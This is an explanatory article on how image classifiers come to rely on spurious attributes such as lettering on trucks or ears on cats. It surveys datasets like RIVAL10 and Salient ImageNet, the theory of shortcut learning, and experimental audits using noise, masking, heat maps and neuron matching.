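# Spurious attributes in image classifiers: how text, ears or wheels become evidence for a class, and how attribute audits expose it

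## What does it mean for a classifier to treat ears or text as evidence for a class?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as truck, car, cat or dog. Developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the labels supplied. The resulting rule can rely on visual properties that nobody had in mind. For example, a classifier might label a small delivery car as "truck". The car has the wheels and metal body of any other car, but it is covered in the name and phone number of a bakery. If the trucks in the training pictures usually carried lettering and the cars seldom did, the lettering may have contributed to the error.

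Saying what "tipped" means takes a little machinery. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, follow a common practice and divide a classifier into two stages. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the embedding. The head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the network that Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, examined, a mid-sized image model named ResNet18, the embedding has 512 numbers and the head is a plain weighted sum for each of ten classes:

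score(truck) = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a₅₁₂z₅₁₂

The z's are the 512 numbers in the picture's embedding, and b and the a's are constants learned in training. The embedding is the head's only input, so lettering can raise the truck score only if it affects those numbers and the truck weights turn that effect into a positive contribution.

An attribute is a visual property that people have a name for, such as wheels, text, ears or metallic. The network doesn't store these names, and none of the 512 numbers has to represent ears on its own. A classifier treats ears as evidence for "cat" when the presence of ears raises the cat score relative to the other scores, with everything else in the picture unchanged. To check this, researchers need pictures in which someone has recorded where the ears are.

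### RIVAL10

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built such a collection, RIVAL10, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. It holds 26,484 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection that is a standard training set for image classifiers. Each of RIVAL10's ten classes merges two ImageNet categories, and every picture has a yes-or-no label for each of 18 attributes. The right-hand column below lists the attributes that occur in more than 70% of a class's training pictures, the cut-off that Mangal and colleagues chose. All 18 attributes appear in that column.

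| Class | ImageNet categories | Common attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | moving van, semi | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall |
| Car | station wagon, convertible | wheels, metallic, rectangular |
| Plane | airliner, military plane | wings, metallic, long, tall |
| Ship | ocean liner, container vessel | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall |
| Cat | Persian cat, Egyptian cat | ears, colored-eyes, hairy |
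| Dog | Labrador, golden retriever | long-snout, floppy-ears, ears, hairy |
| Equine | sorrel, zebra | long-snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy |
| Deer | gazelle, impala | long-snout, horns, ears, hairy |
| Frog | tailed frog, tree frog | wet |
| Bird | goldfinch, house finch | wings, beak, patterned |

The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To qualify, workers had to score at least 0.75 on both precision (the share of ticked attributes that were present) and recall (the share of present attributes that the worker ticked). Of the 218 people who took the test, 90 passed, and 39 of those did the labelling. The researchers also mixed in pictures with known answers, on which precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.84. In a second pass, workers outlined every attribute that somebody had ticked. They could remove wrong ticks in this pass but not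 add missing ones. Seven attributes (metallic, hairy, wet, tall, long, rectangular and patterned) describe the whole object, so they use its outline.

Workers were instructed to mark only what they could see on the main object and to ignore the background. Some of the definitions are looser than the names suggest. "Wet" includes any object that is in water, so a ship can get the label because of the sea around it. "Long" means significantly longer than a human. A station wagon surely qualifies, but "long" is missing from the car row, so at least 30% of the car pictures did not get the label.

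The attribute labels are rough, but they carry a lot of information. Moayeri and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, again a weighted sum for each class, using only these labels as input. It chose the right class for 93.3% of the test pictures, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Such a classifier would tell a truck from a car by the difference between their scores. That difference is a sum with one term per attribute, and a term helps only if its attribute is more frequent in one class than in the other. Wheels, metallic and rectangular are common in both classes, which leaves text, long and tall. Moving vans tend to carry their owner's name and convertibles hardly ever do, so text helps separate trucks from cars in this collection. But a large enough text term would make the classifier label the bakery's car a truck, even though it is neither long nor tall.

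### Core and spurious attributes

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core attributes from spurious ones. A core attribute is always part of what defines the object, as wheels are for a truck. A spurious attribute is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it. Lettering on a truck is spurious in this sense, because the truck is still a truck after somebody paints over the lettering.

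Singla and Feizi paid annotators to look at highlighted regions in ImageNet pictures and judge whether each was core or spurious. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Annotators then marked "limbs" as spurious for "dog", since a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of view. They had applied the definition correctly, but it makes nearly every part of a familiar animal spurious, because the animal is recognisable without any one of them. Singla and Feizi therefore changed the question to whether the region belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. In the questionnaire's examples, a cat's whiskers are part of the cat, while graffiti is not part of a freight car. Under the new question, majorities of five annotators judged 160 of 1,160 visual features spurious, spread over 93 of the 232 classes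 in the study.

One could also test a feature by adding it instead of removing it. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) defines a non-spurious feature as a sufficient cause of the label, so adding it to a picture that lacks it should change the label to the class in question. A dog's face passes this test, but ears alone would not, because cats have them too. Ears also fail the removal test, because a dog without them is still a dog, yet they are plainly part of a dog. The "part of the object" criterion therefore counts them as non-spurious, as most people would want, but it relies on a human definition of the object, which is firm for wheels and rather vague for "tall".

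Singla and Feizi also give a formal version, which they call incomplete. Write L for the label, C for the core attributes and S for the spurious ones. Then

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

or in words: once the core attributes are known, the spurious ones add no information about the class. The equation needs the whole core. With only "wheels, metallic, rectangular" to go on, text still tells a truck from a car quite well, since those three words leave out the cab, the load space and everything else that makes a truck a truck.

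Other researchers use "spurious" differently. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a correlation between two variables with no causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed machine-learning papers and found very few that rely on a causal definition. In most, a correlation counts as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does social harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Lettering is irrelevant to what a truck is, but it will still help identify trucks in new pictures for as long as haulage firms paint their names on them.

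### Surroundings, markings and shared parts

Roads, lettering and wheels can all lead a classifier astray, and they call for different treatment.

A road is outside the object, as is the spurious evidence in most textbook examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists background first among typical spurious attributes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that "harbour" was enough to sustain some correct ship predictions and "forest" some deer predictions. Neither word is among RIVAL10's 18 attributes, whose instructions excluded the background, so an audit restricted to those attributes cannot identify this kind of evidence, except where background information occasionally leaks into an attribute such as "wet".

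Text on a truck is hard to catch as a spurious attribute because it lies within the truck's outline, even though it isn't part of what makes something a truck. If a tester greys out everything around the truck, the text remains, so when the prediction doesn't change, the classifier appears to be relying on the truck itself. Text also appears in the truck row of the table above, so an auditor who accepts the whole row as good evidence will accept text too.

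Wheels and ears are real parts that several classes share, and they are core attributes of each of those classes. In Ye and colleagues' formal definition, a spurious attribute occurs with more than one class, so a model that predicts one class from it misclassifies examples of the other. Wheels fit that definition as well as roads do, but the survey exempts them by restricting the term to features that are not essential to the class. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) offers a closer parallel to wheels. It separates features that are irrelevant to a label, such as the director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as a negation word. In its experiments, deleting a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance. Deleting wheels from a vehicle classifier's representation would presumably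 do the same.

A part shared by several classes misleads when the classifier gives it too much weight. Ears distinguish a cat from a ship but not from a dog, so a high cat score that rests mainly on ears is poorly founded even when the animal is a cat. The choice of training pictures can make this worse. RIVAL10's dogs are all Labradors and golden retrievers, which have hanging ears, while its cats have upright ones. A classifier trained on these pictures could learn to count upright ears as evidence for "cat", and it would then give a German shepherd a lower dog score because of the dog's own ears.

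*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar imbalance with water jets. In ImageNet, jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, and classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. A jet is nearly essential to a fountain but incidental to a fireboat, so whether an attribute is core or spurious depends on the class.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

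A classifier relies on an attribute to the degree that its output changes when the attribute changes and the rest of the picture stays fixed. For text, this is the truck score of a vehicle with lettering minus the truck score of the same vehicle without it. Counting how often trucks carry text in a set of labeled pictures doesn't measure reliance, because the count depends only on the pictures and their labels, not on any classifier.

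The share of a class's pictures that contain an object can differ widely from the share of pictures with that object that belong to the class. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures and part of one in another 15%, so most show no feeder. But within the training set this type of feeder appears only with hummingbirds, and a classifier can exploit that. The researchers collected pictures of feeders without hummingbirds that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Because they kept only pictures on which all four agreed, the collection shows that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it is.

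An attribute can also correlate strongly with a class even when a classifier shows little measurable reliance on it. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out one attribute at a time, accuracy usually fell by less than 1%, even though labels for the same attributes are nearly enough to identify the class. They concluded that attributes people find informative matter little to deep classifiers. That goes further than the test allows. Like the question that led to a dog's limbs being counted as spurious, the test removes one part while the others stay in view. It can show that no single attribute is indispensable, but a classifier may still use all of them. The test also had to skip attributes that cover the whole object. Experiments that measure reliance more directly need careful design.

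A classifier that relies on a spurious attribute can make two kinds of error. It can report the class when only the attribute is present, as with the bakery's car, and it can miss the class when the attribute is absent, as it might with a plain white truck. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. It compared pictures with and without an object, and with and without a cue that usually accompanies it. Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in hydrant-free street scenes as in random hydrant-free pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. The GPT-4o-mini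 figures use the most damaging cue found for each type of object, so they describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

A developer is more likely to notice misses than false positives. An ordinary test set usually includes a few plain white trucks, and each one the classifier misses lowers its measured accuracy. But the test set may include no pictures of a bird feeder without a hummingbird, and Neuhaus and colleagues warn that such false positives tend to be discovered only once the classifier is in use.

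## Why does training make a classifier rely on attributes that only accompany a class?

In a hypothetical training set with equal numbers of trucks and cars, text appears on 75% of the trucks and 10% of the cars. A vehicle with text therefore has an 88% probability of being a truck, and one without text has a 78% probability of being a car. A classifier that used only the presence of text would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

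Training lowers the classifier's average loss over the training pictures. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693, and using text in the way just described lowers it to 0.455. As Ye and colleagues point out, the average does not depend on which attributes are spurious, so an improvement from text counts as much as one from wheels.

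How far text should move the prediction depends on what else is visible. If the vehicle is blurred and the other evidence favours neither class, text raises the probability of "truck" from 50% to 88%. If the body shape favours "car" by 99 to 1, text lowers those odds to about 13 to 1, so the prediction should still be "car". These figures assume that text and body shape vary independently within each class. Text therefore helps most when the core attributes are hard to see, and it helps only while new pictures resemble the training pictures. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression with many input variables, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data from the same source as the training data.

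By this reasoning, a good classifier with a clear view of the bakery's car would not mistake it for a truck. When the core attributes fully determine the class, the ideal classifier ignores text. But Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ordinary training produces shortcuts even then. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour fully determines the label "blond", yet classifiers still learn to use the person's gender.

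### How text can outweigh a perfect core attribute

For example, each picture might be described by two numbers, the first for a core attribute and the second for text. The training set has one truck, at (1, 3), and one car, at (−1, −3). The classifier is again a weighted sum, and a positive total means "truck". Either attribute is enough on its own, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both classify the training set perfectly.

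The loss keeps falling even after the classifier gets an example right. For a truck with score s, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which decreases as s grows. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In this example, if the weights start at zero, that direction is always (1, 3). More generally, when a weighted sum can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the largest-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible.

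With weights (1, 3), the truck scores 1×1 + 3×3 = 10, and text supplies 9 of the 10 points. A truck with the text signal reversed, at (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier labels it a car even though the core attribute still indicates a truck. Text dominates because its signal is three times as large as the core attribute's, and that size also gives it three times the weight.

The largest-margin solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A classifier that uses only the core attribute needs a weight vector of length 1 to give the training truck a score of 1, while the mixture (0.1, 0.3) gives the same score with a length of 0.32.

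In a real classifier, a text signal of 3 would mean that lettering moves the embedding three times as far as the core attribute does. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse this case, a linear head fitted to the output of a finished encoder. They rewrite the squared length of the weights as

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

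where λₖ is the variance of the embeddings along direction k and vₖ is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. A direction along which the pictures vary a lot is cheap to use, whether or not it has anything to do with the meaning of the class.

### Exceptions to the rule

Text always matches the class in the two-picture training set, but a real training set includes some plain white trucks and lettered cars. Adding a truck at (1, −3) and a car at (−1, 3) changes the largest-margin direction to (1, 0), which gives text no weight, however rare the exceptions are. Yet classifiers trained on real pictures still use the spurious attribute. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found two explanations, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

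One reason is geometric and concerns how hard the examples are to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted largest-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and small photographs, with no spurious feature, and found that the classifiers needed larger weights as training examples were added. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Classifying the whole training set by core attributes therefore takes larger weights than classifying only the few exceptions, where the spurious feature doesn't match the class. A largest-margin classifier keeps its weights as small as possible, so it uses the spurious feature for the ordinary examples and gives the core attributes only as much weight as the exceptions need.

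Write r for the length of the weights that the exceptions need divided by the length that all the examples need. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the score by at least 1.6, and the score may have been only 1 before. When r is close to 1, w must be close to zero.

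The statistical explanation is that training stops before it reaches the largest-margin solution. In the example with four kinds of vehicle, suppose that 90% of the vehicles follow the rule. The first step of gradient descent averages over all of them, which gives a core weight of 1 and a text weight of 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. Later steps should remove the text weight, but the gradients shrink as the fit improves. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the text share of the score declines only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, and that it declines more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Halving the share therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

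To isolate this effect, researchers built a balanced dataset and then duplicated the rule-following examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Although duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, neural networks trained on the lopsided version still relied more on the spurious feature, for digits and for photographs with a coloured line added.

### Memorising the exceptions

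A classifier can also fit the exceptions without using the core attribute. Every photograph has details that occur in no other, such as a particular scratch or reflection, and the classifier can use these to memorise the picture.

Puli and colleagues showed that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when its inputs include the correct answer. They trained a plain linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself, another was a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. On new examples, where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, and it did no better after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut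 matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test, run with and without the noise. Both times, the classifier learned the shortcut first and got the majority right. Without noise, it could fit the exceptions only by shifting weight to the core feature, which it did, and it generalised well. With noise, it memorised the exceptions instead. The training loss then went to zero, so training no longer pushed the classifier towards the core feature. A classifier can therefore label every white truck in the training set correctly without having learned anything about white trucks in general.

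Overparameterised models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example, have ample capacity to memorise. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the width of a network that sorted CelebA faces into blond and not blond. They grouped the faces by hair colour and gender, gave rare groups extra weight in training, and recorded the error rate on the group with the most errors proportionally. Blond men were the rarest group. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group in testing, even though their average accuracy was better.

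Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a tendency in training to memorise as little as possible. In a set of 1,000 training pictures (again, invented figures), 50 might be exceptions to the text rule, while 200 might show the core attributes too poorly to classify. A classifier based on text would have to memorise 50 pictures, compared with 200 for one based on the core attributes, so training would favour text. In their simulations, making the model larger worsened its results on the worst group only when the exceptions were rare enough and the spurious feature was clear enough relative to the core one. With equal numbers of exceptions and ordinary examples, larger models did better on that group, which is why some of the retraining methods discussed later discard majority pictures.

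### What the encoder learns

The examples so far assume the classifier is given the attributes as numbers. But an encoder has to learn to extract them from pixels, and some are much easier to extract than others.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten 0 above every picture of a car and a handwritten 1 above every picture of a truck, then trained four standard image networks on the combined pictures. All four reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. One of the architectures reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable, but the networks used only the digits when both were present.

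This preference is known as simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues define simplicity exactly for their artificial datasets, where one feature is simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to classify by it. Networks given one simple feature that was 95% predictive and several complicated ones that were each 100% predictive still used the simple one, and so classified only about 95% of the test examples correctly. The meaning of "simple" is less clear for ears or lettering in a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on such composite pictures because there is no general definition of a feature, and they explain the bias rigorously only for networks with a single hidden layer.

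One possible mechanism is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The amount a training picture changes the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the picture's score for the correct class. This is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.018 at a score of 4. Once the network has learned to use text to give most trucks a score of 4, those pictures change the weights less than a twentieth as much as they did at a score of 0, even though the network could also have learned about cabs and load spaces from them.

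*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, under the simplifying assumption that the network behaves as a linear function of its weights.

*Gradient Starvation* includes a version of the digit task in which colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, against 73.0% for a network that saw only grey digits. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and that alone could explain much of the result. The CelebA experiment is better evidence because hair colour, the core attribute, predicts the label perfectly. Average accuracy was 94.6%,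 but accuracy on blond men was 40.4%. Training with a different penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, so the network could have learned far more about them from the same pictures.

### Predicting which attribute wins

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that the experiments above often mix: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. To measure the effect of availability, they calculate how much an optimal classifier would rely on the shortcut, given the statistics, and subtract this from the network's reliance. The 88% calculation belongs to the part they subtract.

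In their artificial data, the core feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut was never more predictive than that. Networks relied more on the shortcut when it was made larger, and if it was large enough they relied on it over the core feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. The researchers then used pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. ResNet18, the architecture in Hu and colleagues' case study, relied more on the shortcut shape when it covered more pixels, even if its colour was the less reliable guide to the label. With photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings. A haulage firm's name across the whole side of a van would presumably be more available than a phone number on the door.

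However, predictivity and availability may not be fully separable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts through a mathematical approximation to very wide networks. It found that measured availability rose with the correlation between shortcut and label. The measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. This seriously limits its use for trucks, which differ from cars in text, length and height at once.

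A 2026 study of text classifiers tested whether a single number per feature could predict which of two features a classifier would rely on. In each comparison, the two features coincided perfectly in the training data, which might contain only Spanish computer code and English prose. Testing on Spanish prose and English code then showed whether the classifier had learned the language or the kind of text. The study ran 1,326 such comparisons among 37 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and gave each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. For pairs left out when fitting the scores, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier relied on in 92.4% of cases when the whole model was retrained, and in 96.5% when only a linear classifier was fitted to its internal activations.

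For the linear classifiers, a feature's strength closely matched how far the feature moves the average activation. This agrees with the margin example, where the classifier relied on text because it was three times as large. The match was looser when the whole model was retrained, and the resulting strengths correlated only weakly with those from the linear classifiers. Sometimes the feature a model learned also depended on how features were paired. A model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The author left most of the execution to AI agents and estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct. None of the 37 features is visual, so ranking lettering, wheels and ears would require separate experiments.

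### Where theory and experiment disagree

Largest-margin theory predicts that a classifier will use every helpful feature to some extent. In the example with two vehicles, the core attribute still supplied one point in ten. But Shah and colleagues' networks gave the vehicle pictures no weight, and their boundaries ran much closer to the training examples than necessary. *Gradient Starvation* partly reconciles the theory with these results by noting that the theorems about margins in neural networks concern distances in the network's internal representation, where the margin can be large even when it is small in the picture itself.

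The role of model size is also less settled than the CelebA result suggests. Sagawa and colleagues' small networks did better on rare groups only because training gave those groups extra weight. Without that weighting, networks of every size did badly on them. Puli and colleagues' classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so it was not overparameterised, but it still relied on the shortcut. Spare capacity makes memorisation easier, but a classifier doesn't need it to rely on a spurious attribute.

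The studies disagree most sharply about linear classifiers. Hermann and colleagues found them nearly free of availability bias and proved a theorem to that effect, whereas Puli and colleagues and Holstege and colleagues show them relying more on the larger feature. The results probably differ because the data did. Hermann and colleagues' two classes overlapped, so no weighted sum could separate them. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and making a feature 64 times larger only makes its weight 64 times smaller. Puli and colleagues' classes were separable, so countless solutions fitted perfectly, and gradient descent converged to one with small weights, which relies more on large features. Either case could apply to a linear head on a real encoder, depending on whether the encoder's embeddings make the classes separable in the training pictures. If the developer also penalises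 large weights, as is common, Holstege and colleagues' formula covers the penalty too, and the classifier still relies more on high-variance directions.

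## How can one show that a classifier uses an attribute?

Training can lead a classifier to use text to recognise trucks, but only an experiment can show whether a particular classifier does so. Ideally, the experiment would compare the classifier's scores for two pictures that differ only in the lettering, as the definition of reliance suggests. Such pairs are rare, so most researchers have instead damaged part of an existing picture, examined the network's internal numbers, or looked for other pictures in which the attribute and the object appear separately.

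### Adding noise to the object or the background

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's outlines to add random noise either to the main object or to everything around it. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background, the classifier presumably relies more on the object. The researchers froze pretrained encoders and fitted a new linear head for the ten classes to each. Every model was more than 90% accurate on clean pictures. They then tested each model about 350,000 times, using roughly 5,000 test pictures, seven noise levels and ten random draws per level.

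Some models withstand any kind of noise better than others, so the raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare. The researchers therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(m, 1 − m))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and m is the mean of the two. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7, which gives 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that noise in the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did. The scaling makes the measure sensitive to small changes in accuracy when accuracy is nearly perfect. A model with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.92 gets 0.6, although the gap is only 0.06.

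Adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from pictures with tiny changes designed to fool them, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with vulnerability to such changes. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, also tended to score lower than models trained on class labels. As the noise grew stronger, vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them, became relatively more sensitive to the object, while ResNets stayed about the same.

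The class made a large difference too. For ships, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the ship. The paper reports the same for one other class, but identifies it as birds in two places and cats in a third.

This test can show that the background matters, but not which part of it. To find out, Moayeri and colleagues drew heat maps, which highlight the areas that contribute most to a prediction, and looked at the pictures where the highlighted areas fell mostly outside the object. For ships they found water and coastline, and for birds twigs, branches and feeders.

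Equal noise per pixel also changes a large region more in total than a small one, so the researchers repeated the experiment with equal total noise. They found nearly the same pattern, with slightly smaller differences between classes.

The test also can't separate lettering from the vehicle it is painted on, so a classifier that recognised trucks only by their lettering would have a high relative foreground sensitivity.

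### Removing one attribute

RIVAL10 also has outlines for single attributes, which allow a finer test. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out one attribute at a time, most models lost less than 1% of their accuracy. CLIP's ResNets lost the most, about 3.5% on average. The researchers plotted the drops for individual attributes, including wheels, text and ears, but did not give the numbers. They also inserted attributes from elsewhere into pictures. Such swaps come close to the ideal test, but the paper shows them only as examples and reports no accuracies.

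Greying out part of an image can itself cause errors, because the grey patch is a new visual feature. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* calls these errors missingness bias. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces the paper's example of a flatworm photograph with parts blanked out. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the missing regions were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. The picture does look somewhat like a crossword when the gaps are placed at random. A small vision transformer either kept its original label or chose one that suited the visible parts.

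This bias can spoil explanation methods that depend on masking. LIME, for example, hides regions of a picture and estimates each region's importance from how the output changes. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that the bias can make LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

The colour and shape of the mask also matter. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), networks often labelled a prairie grouse a black grouse, and a bee eater a kite or a vulture, when the mask was black. Some networks are trained on images with grey patches and handle such patches well, but they may still use the outline of the patch as evidence. The paper reports signs of this for sunglasses and megaliths.

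Neuhaus and colleagues similarly object that masking an object exactly leaves its silhouette visible, while masking a box around it can hide much of the picture. Greying out the wheels, for example, would leave two grey discs under the vehicle that a classifier could probably still use as wheels.

Masks can therefore bias the result in either direction. An odd pattern of patches lowers accuracy and makes the missing attribute look more important than it is, while a familiar outline keeps accuracy up and has the opposite effect. Leftover outlines might explain why accuracy fell so little on RIVAL10, as might the other attributes still in view, but odd patterns can't.

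Moayeri and colleagues also greyed out whole backgrounds. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. The researchers then trained new classification heads on the greyed pictures to let them adapt to the missing backgrounds, but only the transformers' embeddings still supported high accuracy. A grey background apparently interferes with what a ResNet's encoder extracts from the object, so part of a ResNet's drop in accuracy may come from the grey area itself rather than from the loss of background evidence.

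### Why heat maps are weak evidence

A heat map is quicker to make than any of these tests, and if it highlights the ship, people tend to conclude that the classifier uses the ship.

Moayeri and colleagues compared heat maps with their noise results. They used GradCAM, a common method that traces a score back to positions in one of the network's later layers, and measured how well the highlighted area matched the annotated outline of the object. On average, the match was similar across models whose relative foreground sensitivity differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had well-aligned maps, although they were the models that background noise hurt most relative to object noise. An auditor with only the heat maps would have had no reason to suspect them. The study tested only GradCAM, so other methods might do better.

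A heat map also shows a location but not which attribute the classifier uses there. If it highlights the side of a van, the classifier could be using lettering, a metallic surface or a rectangular shape. Heat maps are still useful for finding suspicious pictures, as they were with the ships and birds, but confirming the suspicion requires a test that changes the picture.

### Matching neurons to attributes

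Researchers can also look for a single neuron, usually one of the numbers in the embedding, that responds to an attribute.

Moayeri and colleagues searched an adversarially trained ResNet50 for a neuron that responds to floppy ears. For each neuron, they took the ten training pictures of dogs on which its value was highest and drew a heat map of the areas that produced the value. They then compared the heat map with the outline of the ears, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered, so that a perfect match would score 1. They chose the neuron with the highest average score as their candidate for "floppy ears".

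The match held up on test pictures of dogs with floppy ears, where the overlap averaged more than 0.5, and a neuron matched to the wheels of cars gave similar results. But when the researchers repeated the search without restricting it to one class, the values of the chosen neurons no longer separated pictures with the attribute from those without it. A neuron that seems to track floppy ears on dogs is therefore not a general detector of floppy ears. The overlap among dogs also had little relation to how strongly the neuron responded.

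Even a perfect match would show only that the network represents the attribute. The dog score might give that neuron no weight. Singla and Feizi took the weights into account when they built Salient ImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with core and spurious regions marked. They defined a neuron's importance for a class as

average value of the neuron × the head's weight from that neuron to the class

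with the average taken over the pictures that the network assigns to the class. A neuron with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the class score on average. This is still only a rough guide to influence on the label, since a neuron that raises every class score equally changes no predictions.

The researchers applied the formula to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose neurons tend to be easier to interpret, and kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes. For each neuron, annotators saw the five pictures that activated it most, heat maps of those pictures, and versions altered to increase the neuron's value. The altered versions helped when a heat map was ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

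The annotators judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, across 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), they judged all five neurons spurious. The researchers then extended each judgement from five pictures to 65, about 5% of the class's training pictures. In a second survey, annotators compared the pictures among the 65 that activated each neuron most and least. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, a majority said the heat maps showed the same attribute. The finished collection has 52,521 pictures.

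With the regions marked, Singla and Feizi tested ordinary networks by adding noise to one region at a time. They used noise rather than black patches because the networks had never trained on pictures with black regions. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drops for some spurious feature and some core feature differed by at least 20 points. The pattern was similar when they equalised the total amount of noise.

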